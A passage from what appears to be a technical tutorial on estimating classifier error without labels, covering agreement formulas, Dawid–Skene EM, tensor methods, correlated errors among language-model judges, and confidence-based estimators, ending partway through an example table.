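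This calculation does not need the disease frequency, unlike the single-classifier formula of Donmez and colleagues, which is sensitive to errors in it. In the earlier example, where 20% of patients are sick, an analyst who believes that 25% are sick would estimate an error rate of 0.02 instead of 0.10. With three classifiers, the hospital can calculate the frequency afterwards. If A has an accuracy of 0.9 and flags 26% of patients, then $(0.26 - 0.1)/0.8 = 20\%$ of them are sick.

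Even when the assumptions hold, the estimate can be wrong for two reasons. First, the square root can be positive or negative. Accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would produce the same agreement rates, so the hospital has to know that at least one classifier is more accurate than chance. Second, weak classifiers make the denominator small, which magnifies sampling error. If sampling error lowered the agreement of B and C from 62% to 60%, the estimated accuracy of A would rise from 0.90 to 0.94.

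Two classifiers have only one agreement rate, which isn't enough to determine both accuracies. An agreement rate of 74% fits accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8, but also 0.98 and 0.75, or 1 and 0.74. If both classifiers are right more than half the time, neither accuracy can be below 0.74, because the other can't exceed 1. The shares of patients that each classifier flags could supply the missing equations when one diagnosis is more common than the other, but only if each classifier is equally accurate on both diagnoses.

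Without that symmetry, each classifier has two unknown error rates, one for the sick and one for the healthy, and the disease frequency is also unknown. Two classifiers therefore have five unknowns. Their answers can combine in four ways, but the frequencies of these combinations sum to 1, so only three are independent. Three classifiers have seven unknowns and seven independent frequencies. Steinhardt and Liang note that the risk is not, in general, identifiable from two sets of independent predictions, but they leave open whether two could give an upper bound.

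### Dawid and Skene: a confusion matrix for each rater

The standard method for the asymmetric case, with any number of classes, comes from Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. Their raters could be doctors, classifiers or both. Every item has a true label that nobody sees, class $j$ has frequency $\pi_j$, and rater $v$ has a confusion matrix $C^v$, where $C^v_{lj}$ is the probability of answering $l$ when the truth is $j$. If the raters' answers are independent given the label, the probability of a particular set of answers $r_1, \dots, r_V$ is

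$$p(r_1, \dots, r_V) = \sum_j \pi_j \prod_v C^v_{r_vj}.$$

If we knew the labels, we could fill in each confusion matrix by counting. If we knew the matrices, we could use Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each label is. The expectation-maximisation algorithm (EM) alternates between these two calculations:

1. For each item $i$, start with a guess $\gamma_i(j)$ at the probability that its label is $j$, such as the share of raters who chose $j$.
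2. Estimate the class frequencies and confusion matrices by counting, with each item split between the labels in proportion to $\gamma$:
$$\pi_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \gamma_i(j), \qquad C^v_{lj} = \frac{\sum_{i:\,r_{iv}=l}\gamma_i(j)}{\sum_i \gamma_i(j)}.$$
3. Recompute the label probabilities, $\gamma_i(j) \propto \pi_j\prod_v C^v_{r_{iv}j}$, scaled to sum to 1 for each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing. The error rate of rater $v$ is then $1 - \sum_j \pi_jC^v_{jj}$.

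Suppose A flags a photograph that B and C clear, and the current estimates are the accuracies above and a melanoma rate of 20%. Melanoma has weight $0.2 \times 0.9 \times 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.0108$ and benign has weight $0.8 \times 0.1 \times 0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.0448$, so the probability of melanoma is 0.19. In the next round of counting, this photograph adds 0.19 of a caught melanoma and 0.81 of a false alarm to A's record.

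No round lowers the likelihood, but the algorithm can stop at a local maximum. Swapping two labels throughout leaves the likelihood unchanged. Starting from the raters' votes usually leads to the solution in which most raters are right most of the time, but that is an assumption about the raters that we cannot confirm from the data.

### Steinhardt and Liang: from agreement to any decomposable loss

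Dawid and Skene's model requires answers from a short list. Such answers are enough to estimate the error rate, but other losses depend on how confident the classifier was. The log loss, for example, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the true class, so a wrong diagnosis made with 99% confidence has a much higher loss than one made with 51%. Fitting a full model of the raw scores would require an amount of data that grows exponentially with the number of classes. Steinhardt and Liang avoid this by using only averages of the scores, which is again the method of moments.

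Their *three-view assumption* has two parts. The input must split into three views $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ that are independent given the label in the target distribution, and the loss must split in the same way:

$$L(y, f(x)) = A(x) - \sum_{v=1}^{3} f_v(x_v, y).$$

A model might diagnose a disease from a photograph, a blood test and a genetic test. A separate neural network turns each of these into a score for every class, the model adds the three scores, and a softmax turns the totals into probabilities. The log loss of this model has the required form, with $A(x)$ as the logarithm of the softmax's denominator, which doesn't involve the label. A model with more than three views also qualifies, because the analyst can group them into three. The raw inputs don't have to be independent as long as the scores are.

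For each view, the *conditional risk matrix* $M_v$ contains the average score for class $i$ when the true class is $j$:

$$(M_v)_{ij} = E[f_v(x_v, i)\,|\,y = j].$$

If the scores are simply 1 for the predicted class and 0 for the others, this is the confusion matrix. The risk depends only on the diagonals of the three matrices, the class frequencies, and an average that needs no labels:

$$R = E[A(x)] - \sum_j \pi_j\sum_{v=1}^{3}(M_v)_{jj}.$$

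To find the matrices, let $h_v$ be the list of scores that view $v$ gives to the $k$ classes, and let $\mu_{vj}$ be column $j$ of $M_v$, the average of that list within class $j$. Within a class the views are independent, so the average of a product is the product of the averages. Adding up the classes gives three kinds of moment equation,

$$E[h_v] = \sum_j\pi_j\mu_{vj}, \qquad E[h_v\otimes h_{v'}] = \sum_j\pi_j\,\mu_{vj}\otimes\mu_{v'j} \quad (v \neq v'),$$

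$$E[h_1\otimes h_2\otimes h_3] = \sum_j\pi_j\,\mu_{1j}\otimes\mu_{2j}\otimes\mu_{3j},$$

where $\otimes$ means the table of all products of entries. Everything on the left is an average over unlabelled inputs.

The last equation breaks a $k \times k \times k$ table into $k$ simple pieces, one per class. Finding the pieces is called *tensor decomposition*. A flat $k \times k$ table splits into such pieces in infinitely many ways, which is why two views are not enough. The three-dimensional table splits in only one way, apart from the order of the pieces, if the columns of each $M_v$ are linearly independent. The full procedure is:

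1. Run the model on the unlabelled target inputs and record the scores from each view.
2. Average the scores, their products in pairs and their products in threes.
3. Decompose the three-way table to obtain the columns of the matrices and the class frequencies.
4. Match each recovered class to a label, choosing the matching with the lowest estimated risk.
5. Insert the matched matrices and frequencies into the formula for $R$.

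In step 4, a standard matching algorithm finds the best order of the classes in time proportional to $k^3$, without trying every possible order, of which there are about 3.6 million for ten classes.

### Why the labels come back in an unknown order

The decomposition recovers each group's average scores but not which group is "melanoma", because swapping the labels leaves the unlabelled data unchanged. Step 4 gives the lowest risk under any assignment of labels to groups, which Steinhardt and Liang call the *optimistic risk*. It equals the true risk if, within each true class, the model's average loss for the correct label is no higher than for any other label. Otherwise, it can be too low but never too high. For example, a binary classifier that is wrong on 90% of patients would appear to have an error rate of 10%.

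### How many unlabelled inputs are enough

Steinhardt and Liang prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, their method recovers the matrices and frequencies to within $\varepsilon$, up to the order of the classes, from

$$n = \text{poly}\left(k, \frac{1}{\pi_{\min}}, \frac{1}{\lambda}, \tau\right)\cdot\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

inputs, where "poly" stands for some polynomial in the four quantities.

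- $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. Halving it quadruples the number of inputs.
- $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure. It enters through a logarithm, so extra certainty is cheap.
- $k$ is the number of classes.
- $\pi_{\min}$ is the frequency of the rarest class. If one lesion in a thousand belongs to it, most of the photographs contain no information about how the model scores that class.
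- $\tau$ is the average of the summed squared scores, and measures how widely the loss varies.
- $\lambda$ is the smallest singular value of the three matrices. It is close to zero when a view gives nearly the same average scores to two classes, or to some mixture of classes.

For a binary classifier that is equally accurate on both classes, the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix is $q$. In the three-classifier example, $\lambda$ is therefore 0.4, the value of $q$ for C, the weakest classifier. If C's predictions were coin tosses, $\lambda$ would be 0 and no number of photographs would be enough.

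The formula does not depend on the number of features, the distance between source and target, or how the model was trained. But a polynomial can have large exponents, and the theorem from which Steinhardt and Liang derive theirs requires a number of inputs that grows at least as fast as $k^{10}$. In practice they found roughly cubic growth. A hospital can use the theorem to see what makes the problem hard, but not to decide how many photographs to collect.

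The method extends to sequences, such as a label for each word in a sentence, if each label depends directly only on its neighbours. It can also handle classes with hidden subtypes. For example, a handwritten 4 may have an open or a closed top, so different parts of the image are related even among images of 4s. The views then need only be independent given the subtype, provided that the analyst can add outputs to each view that distinguish the subtypes.

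### Learning from the estimated risk

If we can estimate the risk of any model without labels, we can also search for a model with a low estimated risk. For logistic regression with parameters $\theta$ and features $\phi_v$, the risk has the form

$$R(\theta) = E[A(\theta; x)] - \theta^\top\bar\phi, \qquad \bar\phi = \sum_{v=1}^{3}E[\phi_v(x_v, y)].$$

The true labels affect only $\bar\phi$, which the same tensor method can estimate. Choosing $\theta$ is then a convex optimisation problem. If the estimate of $\bar\phi$ is off by at most $\varepsilon$ and we restrict $\theta$ to length at most $\rho$, the learned model's risk is at most $2\varepsilon\rho$ above the best available. Learning typically needs about $d$ times as many inputs as estimating the risk of one fixed model, where $d$ is the number of parameters.

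The order of the classes matters more here. A model that swaps "melanoma" and "benign" throughout has the same optimistic risk as the correct model, so a search guided by optimistic risk could end at either. Steinhardt and Liang therefore require a *seed model*, an existing model whose optimistic risk equals its true risk. The seed model can be quite inaccurate because it is used only to match each recovered class to its name, so a model trained on a few labels or on a related distribution may be good enough. Matching is harder when swapping two labels would hardly change the seed model's risk.

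Steinhardt and Liang tested both uses on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, altered to guarantee that the assumption held. For each image, they chose a digit, picked three separate pictures of it at random, and took every third pixel from each. They trained the model on 10,000 of these images. The target data were 10,000 more, with each pixel's brightness changed according to its distance from the centre. A parameter $a$ set the strength of the distortion, from 0 (none) to 10.

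The risk estimates were accurate over the whole range of distortion. They were compared with two baselines, one that assumed the risk had not changed and one that took the model's own confidence as accurate. The results for learning were more mixed. When the distortion was small, the adapted model did worse than the original. As the distortion grew, it did far better than the original and about as well as a model trained on labelled target images. With a seed model trained on only 300 labelled images, it still did well in general, though less consistently, and the tensor decomposition sometimes produced such a poor starting point that Steinhardt and Liang had to train a different seed model.

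This is good evidence that the algorithm works when its assumption is true. But an ordinary photograph doesn't consist of three independent pictures of the same disease, and Steinhardt and Liang call the three-view assumption the most restrictive part of their method.

### Known frequencies or normal scores instead

Donmez and colleagues maximise the same kind of likelihood as Dawid and Skene, but fix the class frequencies at known values. With three binary classifiers, this leaves six unknowns to estimate from seven observable numbers. If the frequencies are unequal, fixing them also identifies which class is which, because swapping the class names would no longer match the known frequencies. The fitted model can combine the classifiers' answers into one diagnosis, as in step 3 of EM, and an analyst can run each classifier on only some of the inputs. However, the method needs the class frequencies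 in advance, and a new hospital's disease frequency may also have shifted.

Independent predictors are not always available, and Balasubramanian and colleagues need only one classifier. Their method, which fits a normal curve to a linear classifier's scores in each class, has three steps:

1. Compute the score of every unlabelled input.
2. With the class frequencies fixed, find the two means and two standard deviations that make the scores most likely.
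3. Compute the expected loss within each fitted curve, and average the two results using the class frequencies.

Suppose that 20% of lesions are melanomas and the classifier flags lesions with positive scores. If the fitted curves have means of 1 for melanomas and −1.5 for benign lesions, both with standard deviation 1, then 15.9% of the melanoma curve lies below zero and 6.7% of the benign curve lies above it. The estimated error rate is $0.2 \times 0.159 + 0.8 \times 0.067 = 0.085$.

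Balasubramanian and colleagues applied this method to newsgroup messages. They trained classifiers to separate pairs of broad topics and tested them on messages with a different mix of subtopics. Over six pairs, the true log loss ranged from 0.47 to 0.71, and the estimates were off by 0.005 to 0.024. For science versus computing, the true loss was 0.709, worse than the 0.693 a model would get by giving every message a probability of one half. The estimate was within 0.01 of the true loss, so it correctly showed that the model was not worth using. The estimates were much less accurate for the exponential loss, which a few extreme scores can dominate.

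They also trained classifiers without labels by minimising the estimated risk. These classifiers had an error rate of about 10% both on news text and on telling the digit 1 from the digit 2. Ordinary training with labels gave error rates of 5% on one task and 7% on the other. On the news text, where the true frequency of one class was 30%, assuming a slightly wrong frequency did little harm, but assuming a badly wrong one did a lot.

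| Method | Predictors needed | Assumption about errors or scores | Class frequencies | What settles which class is which |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement formula | Three binary classifiers | Independent given the label; same accuracy in both classes | Not needed | Knowing that one classifier beats a coin |
| Dawid and Skene | Three or more raters | Independent given the label | Estimated | Starting from the raters' votes |
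| Steinhardt and Liang | One model with three views | Scores independent given the label | Estimated | Choosing the lowest risk |
| Donmez and colleagues | One or more | Same accuracy in every class for one classifier; independence given the label if estimated jointly | Known | Unequal frequencies |
| Balasubramanian and colleagues | One linear classifier | Scores normal within each class | Known, or at least which class is more common | Unequal frequencies |

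### Nine language models and no answer key

A recent application of Dawid and Skene's idea replaces the raters with language models. In *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026) tested whether agreement alone could show which models to trust. They gave 1,440 multiple-choice questions and 120 school mathematics problems to nine small models (at most 3 billion parameters), whose accuracies ranged from 24% to 75%.

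Each model has a single reliability $r$ instead of a confusion matrix. It gives the true answer with probability $r$, and otherwise gives one of the other candidate answers, all equally likely. Rozza and colleagues drew eight answers per model to each question, used EM on half of the questions to estimate the reliabilities, and tested on the other half, repeating this for ten random splits. When there are $K$ candidate answers, a model's vote has the weight

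$$w = \log\frac{r(K-1)}{1-r},$$

and the model divides that vote among the answers in proportion to how often it gave them. With four candidates, a model with reliability 0.75 has a weight of 2.20 and one with reliability 0.45 has a weight of 0.90, so the better model outvotes two of the weaker ones. A model with reliability below 0.25 has a negative weight, and its support counts against an answer. This happened to the weakest of the nine.

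With at least three fixed options, this simplified model also avoids the problem of exchanged labels. Rozza and colleagues prove that three models whose reliabilities differ from chance are enough to identify every reliability, even if all three do worse than chance. This works because the simplified model assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly, and exchanging the true answer with a wrong one would make the spread uneven. With two options there is only one wrong answer, so the ambiguity returns.

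| Rule | Used the answer key | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, one answer per model | No | 63.0% |
| Equal weights, eight answers per model | No | 71.4% |
| Best single model | To choose the model | 75.0% |
| Weights from measured accuracy, eight answers per model | To set the weights | 76.2% |
| Weights from agreement, eight answers per model | No | 76.9% |

The weights learned from agreement did slightly better than those fitted to labels. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.1 to 1.2 percentage points if we hold the fitted weights constant, but from −0.6 to 2.0 if we include the variation from refitting them. The labels gave no detectable advantage, but this does not show that the two methods are equally good. Most of the gain over the best single model came from the mathematics problems, where that model was unusually weak.

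EM could also fail badly. When Rozza and colleagues counted a model's eight answers as a single piece of evidence, the fit collapsed for 58 of the 84 possible groups of three models, with an average accuracy of 16%. In those fits, every model appeared to be usually wrong. Even with all nine models and one answer each, the highest-likelihood solution found was only about 9% accurate, so choosing the solution with the best fit would have been a mistake. EM found the good solution when every reliability started at 0.6 and the bad one when they started at 0.3. Checking how often the combined answer matches the most common one can help detect collapsed fits without labels. Flagging fits with agreement below 40% caught 54 of the 58 collapsed fits and wrongly flagged 2 of the other 26.

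The results are less encouraging for estimating risk than for combining answers. Choosing good weights mainly requires ranking the models correctly with sensible gaps between them, whereas estimating risk requires the accuracies themselves. Rozza and colleagues also ran two related label-free estimators by Ai and colleagues (2026) on the multiple-choice questions. Both ranked the models almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.97), but they overestimated every model's accuracy, by an average of 14 percentage points for one estimator and 10 for the other. The fitted probabilities for the combined answers were further off. They averaged 99.1%, which implies an error rate of about 1%, but the actual error rate was 23%. The models chose the same wrong answer more often than they would have if their errors were independent, and the calculation counts each such agreement as evidence that the answer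 is right.

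## Testing whether errors are independent

When two classifiers make the same mistakes, they agree more often, and the three-classifier formula then overestimates their accuracy. In the earlier example, A, B and C have true accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. A makes 10 mistakes in every 100 photographs, and if errors were independent, B would get 2 of those 10 wrong. Suppose B gets 7 of them wrong instead, perhaps because both classifiers learned from photographs taken with one camera. Neither accuracy has changed, but A and B now agree on 84% of the photographs instead of 74%. C's errors are unrelated to theirs, so C still agrees with A on 66% and with B on 62%.

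The formula now gives

$$q_A^2 = \frac{0.68 \times 0.32}{0.24} = 0.907,$$

and the estimated accuracies are 0.98, 0.86 and 0.67. A's estimated error rate is 2.4%, when the true rate is 10%. C, whose errors are independent, looks slightly worse than it is.

The three agreement rates show no sign of a problem. They are just enough to determine the three accuracies, so no data remain to test the assumption that errors are independent. The formula gives an impossible accuracy, above 1, only when A and B agree on more than 87.5% of photographs, which would require B to share almost nine of A's ten mistakes.

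### How often language models share mistakes

Several groups have used questions with known answers to measure whether language models' errors are dependent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. For 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions, the average was 42%, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. For 71 models on 14,042 questions from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% at random. The cause could be shared training data or a tempting wrong option. Either one violates conditional independence given the label.

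More accurate models shared more of their wrong answers. In a regression on the HELM data, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average had an agreement rate about 0.135 higher than two average models. Having the same developer added 0.022. On the larger set of models, the corresponding increases were 0.050 and 0.066. In a third dataset, where 20 models rated 1,800 pairings of résumés and job descriptions, more accurate models' deviations from human ratings were also more correlated.

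Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expressed dependence as a number of votes. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators served as the answer key. If $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two models' errors, then $k$ models are worth

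$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. With $\bar\phi = 0.391$, nine models are worth 2.18. More models with the same average correlation could never be worth more than $1/0.391 = 2.6$. On two other sets of 1,000 items, the nine were worth 2.35 and 2.48.

In a simulation with independent errors, the nine models' majority vote was right about 94% of the time. The real panel's vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. Differences in item difficulty would alone make some errors coincide, but they explained little of the correlation. When Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items on which humans disagreed about equally, the average correlation fell to 0.06. Weighting the votes by accuracy, or with Dawid and Skene's method, closed at most 11% of the accuracy gap between the real and simulated panels on any dataset.

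That panel included older models such as GPT-4o. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) also tested the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Its judges chose the better of two responses. The main panel had ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two prompt styles each, and on 1,133 pairs they were worth 3.5 independent votes. The table compares several panels on the same 400 pairs.

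| Judges | Average accuracy | Average error correlation | Effective votes | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models | 0.66 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 0.705 |
| Three Gemini models | 0.87 | 0.42 | 1.6 | 0.882 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 0.933 |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models | 0.78 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 0.915 |

The three most accurate models come from different companies but count as only 1.4 effective votes. They still outperform the mixed panel, which has 3.8, so the number of effective votes is a poor guide to a panel's accuracy. The number matters more for statistical tests. For one type of question, treating the ten judges' votes as independent produced a significant difference between two systems in 79% of simulated comparisons, compared with 52% when treating each pair of responses as a single observation.

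Wrong reference labels may explain part of the high error correlation among accurate models. Suppose that 4% of the labels are wrong and that two judges, each truly right 96% of the time, err independently. Scored against those labels, each judge is right 92% of the time, and their measured errors have a correlation of 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation for their ten open-weight judges. But those judges were wrong on more than a third of the pairs, so wrong labels affected their correlation less than they might affect that of the frontier models.

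Where the right answer is a matter of judgement, models can agree with one another much more than with people. Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Validity*, had three models from different companies explain why students went wrong in 100 excerpts from mathematics tutoring. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.755 to 0.781 between models, compared with 0.524 to 0.597 between each model and the agreed human labels.

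If the models' errors were independent, and each model either recognised the right label or guessed according to the label frequencies, the kappa between two models would be the product of their kappas with the truth, here only about 0.3. Someone who had only the models' answers and assumed independence would infer kappas with the truth of 0.86 to 0.89. The human labels are uncertain too, since the two human raters had a kappa of only 0.588 before they discussed their differences. Even so, the models clearly shared a bias towards diagnosing a conceptual misunderstanding, even in many excerpts where the humans found too little evidence for any diagnosis.

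### Checks that need no labels

A hospital without diagnoses can't measure error correlations, but it can look for contradictions in the classifiers' answers. Three classifiers are enough for one check, which uses the share of patients that each one flags. If 20% of patients are sick, A, B and C flag 26%, 32% and 38%. Under the inflated accuracies from the opening example, the flag rates of A and B each imply that 25% of patients are sick, but C's implies 14%. The mismatch shows that some assumption is false, but not necessarily independence, since it could also arise because a classifier is less accurate on one diagnosis than on the other. The check has no power when half of the patients are sick.

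A fourth classifier makes it possible to test the agreement rates themselves. Let D be a blood test with an accuracy of 0.75 and independent errors. Four classifiers have six agreement rates and only four unknown accuracies, which leaves two *over-identifying restrictions*, equations that must hold if the assumptions are true:

$$(2a_{AB}-1)(2a_{CD}-1) = (2a_{AC}-1)(2a_{BD}-1) = (2a_{AD}-1)(2a_{BC}-1).$$

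Each product equals $q_Aq_Bq_Cq_D$, which is 0.096 here. When A and B share mistakes, the first product rises to 0.136 and the other two stay at 0.096. The analyst can resample the photographs to see whether the difference is larger than sampling error. If it is, this suggests that either A and B or C and D share mistakes, and the analyst would need a fifth classifier to tell which pair does.

Another check is to drop one classifier at a time and repeat the estimate. With the same shared mistakes, the four possible groups of three give these accuracies:

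| Classifiers used | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.67 | |
| A, B, D | 0.98 | 0.86 | | 0.71 |
| A, C, D | 0.90 | | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| B, C, D | | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| True accuracy | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

A's estimate changes only when B leaves, and B's only when A leaves. Any group without both of them gives the right answers.

For questions with $K \ge 3$ options, a similar comparison follows from a formula that Rozza and colleagues use to prove identifiability. Let $x_i(v)$ be the share of model $i$'s answers that went to option $v$, minus $1/K$. Write $A_{ij}$ for the average of $\sum_v x_i(v)x_j(v)$ over questions, and $A_{ijk}$ for the same average with three models. The reliability of model $k$ is then

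$$r_k = \frac{1}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K-2}\cdot\frac{A_{ijk}}{A_{ij}}.$$

Each model's reliability can be estimated using any two of the other models as $i$ and $j$, so a panel of nine gives 28 estimates per model. If the independence assumption holds, these estimates should agree up to sampling error. Rozza and colleagues use the formula only in the proof, so how well this comparison works as a test is unknown.

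Both the product test and the drop-one test can miss dependence that affects several classifiers in the same way. Suppose that a fifth of the photographs are blurred and that A, B and C can only guess at random on those, while the blood test is unaffected. If the overall accuracies are the same as before, A must be perfect on clear photographs. All three products are then 0.12, and every group of three gives the same estimates for A, B and C, which are too high at 0.95, 0.84 and 0.72. The blood test's estimate falls to 0.72.

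The hospital could detect the blur from an excess of unanimous answers. Under the fitted model, all four classifiers should agree on 41.5% of patients, and the observed share is 41.9%. But with 10,000 patients, the sampling error is about half a percentage point, so this hospital would probably miss the difference. With only three binary classifiers, the check is useless because the pairwise agreement rates already determine the share of unanimous answers.

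Excess unanimity is much easier to see with an answer key. Among Kohli's 1,000 items, all nine models were right on 290 and all nine were wrong on 51. If errors were independent and all items equally hard, we would expect about 29 and 0.04 such items, given the models' error rates. Without the key, an analyst must compare the observed unanimity with what the fitted model predicts. If the fit overestimates accuracy, it also predicts more unanimous answers, which hides part of the excess.

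None of these checks can detect a mistake that every classifier makes in the same way. Suppose 5% of the lesions are melanomas without pigment, and all the classifiers classify them exactly as they would benign lesions. The answers then have the same distribution as they would if those lesions were benign. An analyst would estimate A's accuracy at 0.90 and every check would pass, although the true accuracy is $0.95 \times 0.9 + 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.86$.

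### Repairs and what they cost

The simplest fix is to keep only one classifier from each related group. The table shows that the estimates for A, C and D are correct when B is dropped. This removes a predictor, and at least three must remain. It also requires knowing which classifiers are related, and for language models the developer's name is an unreliable guide. Kim and colleagues found more shared errors within a company. Hossain and colleagues found that judges from the same model family had less correlated errors than other judges on one dataset and more correlated errors on another. In the nine-model panel of Rozza and colleagues, pairs with a common lineage chose the same wrong answer 10.3 percentage points more often than they would if their errors were independent, and unrelated pairs did so 11.6 points more often.

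Capability may be a better basis for choosing models. The errors of frontier and open-weight judges had an average correlation of only 0.07 in Hossain and colleagues' data. But adding weak classifiers to gain independence makes the estimates noisier.

A statistical model can also include the dependence between errors. Rozza and colleagues did this by adding a second hidden variable for each question, a wrong answer that several models tend to give. Each model has its own susceptibility to that answer. In one version, models within a lineage share the wrong answer, and in the other, the whole panel does. With eight answers per model, the fitted susceptibilities were high, averaging up to 0.8, but the accuracy of the combined answers fell by 0.6 points in the lineage version and 0.4 in the panel version. With one answer per model, almost nothing changed. They tested only the combined answers,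 so the extension might still improve the estimated reliabilities.

Extra hidden variables also reduce the number of restrictions available for checking. Four binary classifiers produce 15 independent frequencies, and Dawid and Skene's model has 9 unknowns. Adding another hidden class, such as blurred melanomas, raises the unknowns to 14.

Finally, an analyst can drop the independence assumption and report a range for the error rate. When two classifiers disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong, so their error rates add up to at least their rate of disagreement. In the opening example, the three disagreement rates are 16%, 34% and 38%, so the average error rate of A, B and C is at least 14.7%. The true average is 20%. Disagreement rates give no useful upper limit, because classifiers that agree may all be wrong. If the classifiers always agree, the lower limit is zero.

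In *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) derive bounds on a related quantity, the share $\theta$ of items whose true label is positive, while allowing any dependence between errors. They prove that a panel's answers alone are consistent with any $\theta$ from 0 to 1, because the answers might be unrelated to the truth. Assuming that positive items receive at least as many positive answers as negative items do doesn't help, since the two could receive equally many.

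What does help is a guarantee, taken from labelled data, that a model flags at least a share $a$ of the positive items and clears at least a share $b$ of the negative ones. If the model flags a share $m$ of all items, then

$$\frac{m+b-1}{b} \le \theta \le \frac{m}{a}.$$

One test of this method used 1,000 chatbot responses, of which experts had judged 65% toxic. GPT-4 flagged 56.2%. Under the cautious assumption that GPT-4 correctly labels at least $a = 0.755$ of toxic responses and $b = 0.823$ of non-toxic ones, the toxic share must lie between 0.468 and 0.744. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 were less accurate and did not narrow the range.

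The same guarantees bound GPT-4's error rate, but only loosely. They imply that it is at most 0.245 without using the unlabelled responses, and at most 0.22 given the share of them that GPT-4 flagged. The lower bound is 0, because GPT-4 might have flagged exactly the toxic responses. Its measured error rate was 0.18.

The lower bound on $\theta$ becomes trivial when the model flags no more items than its permitted false alarms could explain ($m \le 1-b$), and the upper bound becomes trivial when $m \ge a$. The upper bound was trivial for another 28,194 responses, for which only the number of positive votes per response had been kept. The models flagged 61.6% of these on average, more than the average guarantee of $a = 0.601$, so the range ran from 0.554 to 1. Both bounds are trivial at once only if $a + b \le 1$, which random guessing can satisfy. Keeping each model's answers separately narrows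 the range. On the 1,000 labelled responses, the range was 0.38 wide with vote counts alone and 0.21 wide with separate answers, both without the cautious adjustment.

The guarantees must also hold on the target. If a hospital takes $a$ and $b$ from another hospital's patients, it is again assuming label shift. Unlabelled data can sometimes show that a guarantee has failed. If one model's guarantees imply that at most 30% of patients are sick and another's imply at least 40%, and sampling error can't explain the gap, at least one of the guarantees must be false.

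## Estimating accuracy from confidence and agreement

The estimators so far follow from stated assumptions about the data or the classifiers' errors. Others rely on patterns observed in trained neural networks. A network tends to be less confident on data where it makes more mistakes, and two networks tend to agree less often on such data. A hospital can use these patterns to estimate accuracy on ordinary photographs without knowing the disease frequency or finding independent predictors. But nobody has proved that the patterns must hold on new data, and no estimator, including those below, works for every shift.

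*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes methods that use only the model's outputs on the new data, methods that measure how far the new data lie from the training data in the model's representation, and methods that compare several models.

### Average confidence

A classifier usually produces a probability for each class, and its *confidence* is the largest of these. *Average confidence* estimates the target accuracy as the mean confidence over the $n$ target inputs:

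$$\hat A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_j f_j(x_i).$$

The estimate is right if the model is *calibrated* on the target, meaning, for example, that predictions made with 90% confidence are correct 90% of the time. Neural networks are often overconfident even on source data. The usual remedy is *temperature scaling*, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. The analyst chooses the constant so that confidence matches accuracy on labelled source data.

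A classifier that is calibrated on the source may not be calibrated on the target. Suppose a classifier is about 80% confident on both sharp and blurred photographs, but is right on 90% of the sharp ones and 70% of the blurred ones. If half of the source photographs are blurred, it is calibrated there. If 90% of the new hospital's photographs are blurred, its accuracy falls to $0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 72\%$, but its average confidence is still 80%. Covariate shift holds in this example, so importance weighting could detect the drop by comparing the photographs, but no method that uses only this classifier's confidences could detect it.

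In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue that average confidence tends to be too high under distribution shift, and that the excess depends on how far the frequencies of the predicted classes are from the true ones. They instead estimate the error rate from the optimal-transport distance between the detector's output probabilities and the label frequencies in the training data. Suppose 10% of the training examples contained a target, but the detector now reports a target with full confidence in 30% of cases. The distance is then 20%, which is a sensible estimate of the error rate if targets are as common as before. But if targets really have become three times as common, the method counts correct detections as errors.

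A simpler correction, *difference of confidences*, starts from the source accuracy and subtracts the fall in average confidence from source to target. It corrects for overconfidence that is the same on both, but not for overconfidence that grows with the shift.

### Average thresholded confidence

*Average thresholded confidence* (ATC), which Garg and colleagues introduced, uses confidence only to rank predictions, so the values don't have to be accurate probabilities. It has four steps:

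1. Take labelled source examples that did not train the model, and measure the model's error rate on them.
2. Choose a threshold $t$ so that the share of these examples with confidence below $t$ equals that error rate.
3. Compute the model's confidence on every target input.
4. Report the share of target inputs below $t$ as the estimated target error rate.

Here is an example with ten photographs from each hospital, sorted by confidence:

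| Photograph | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source confidence | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
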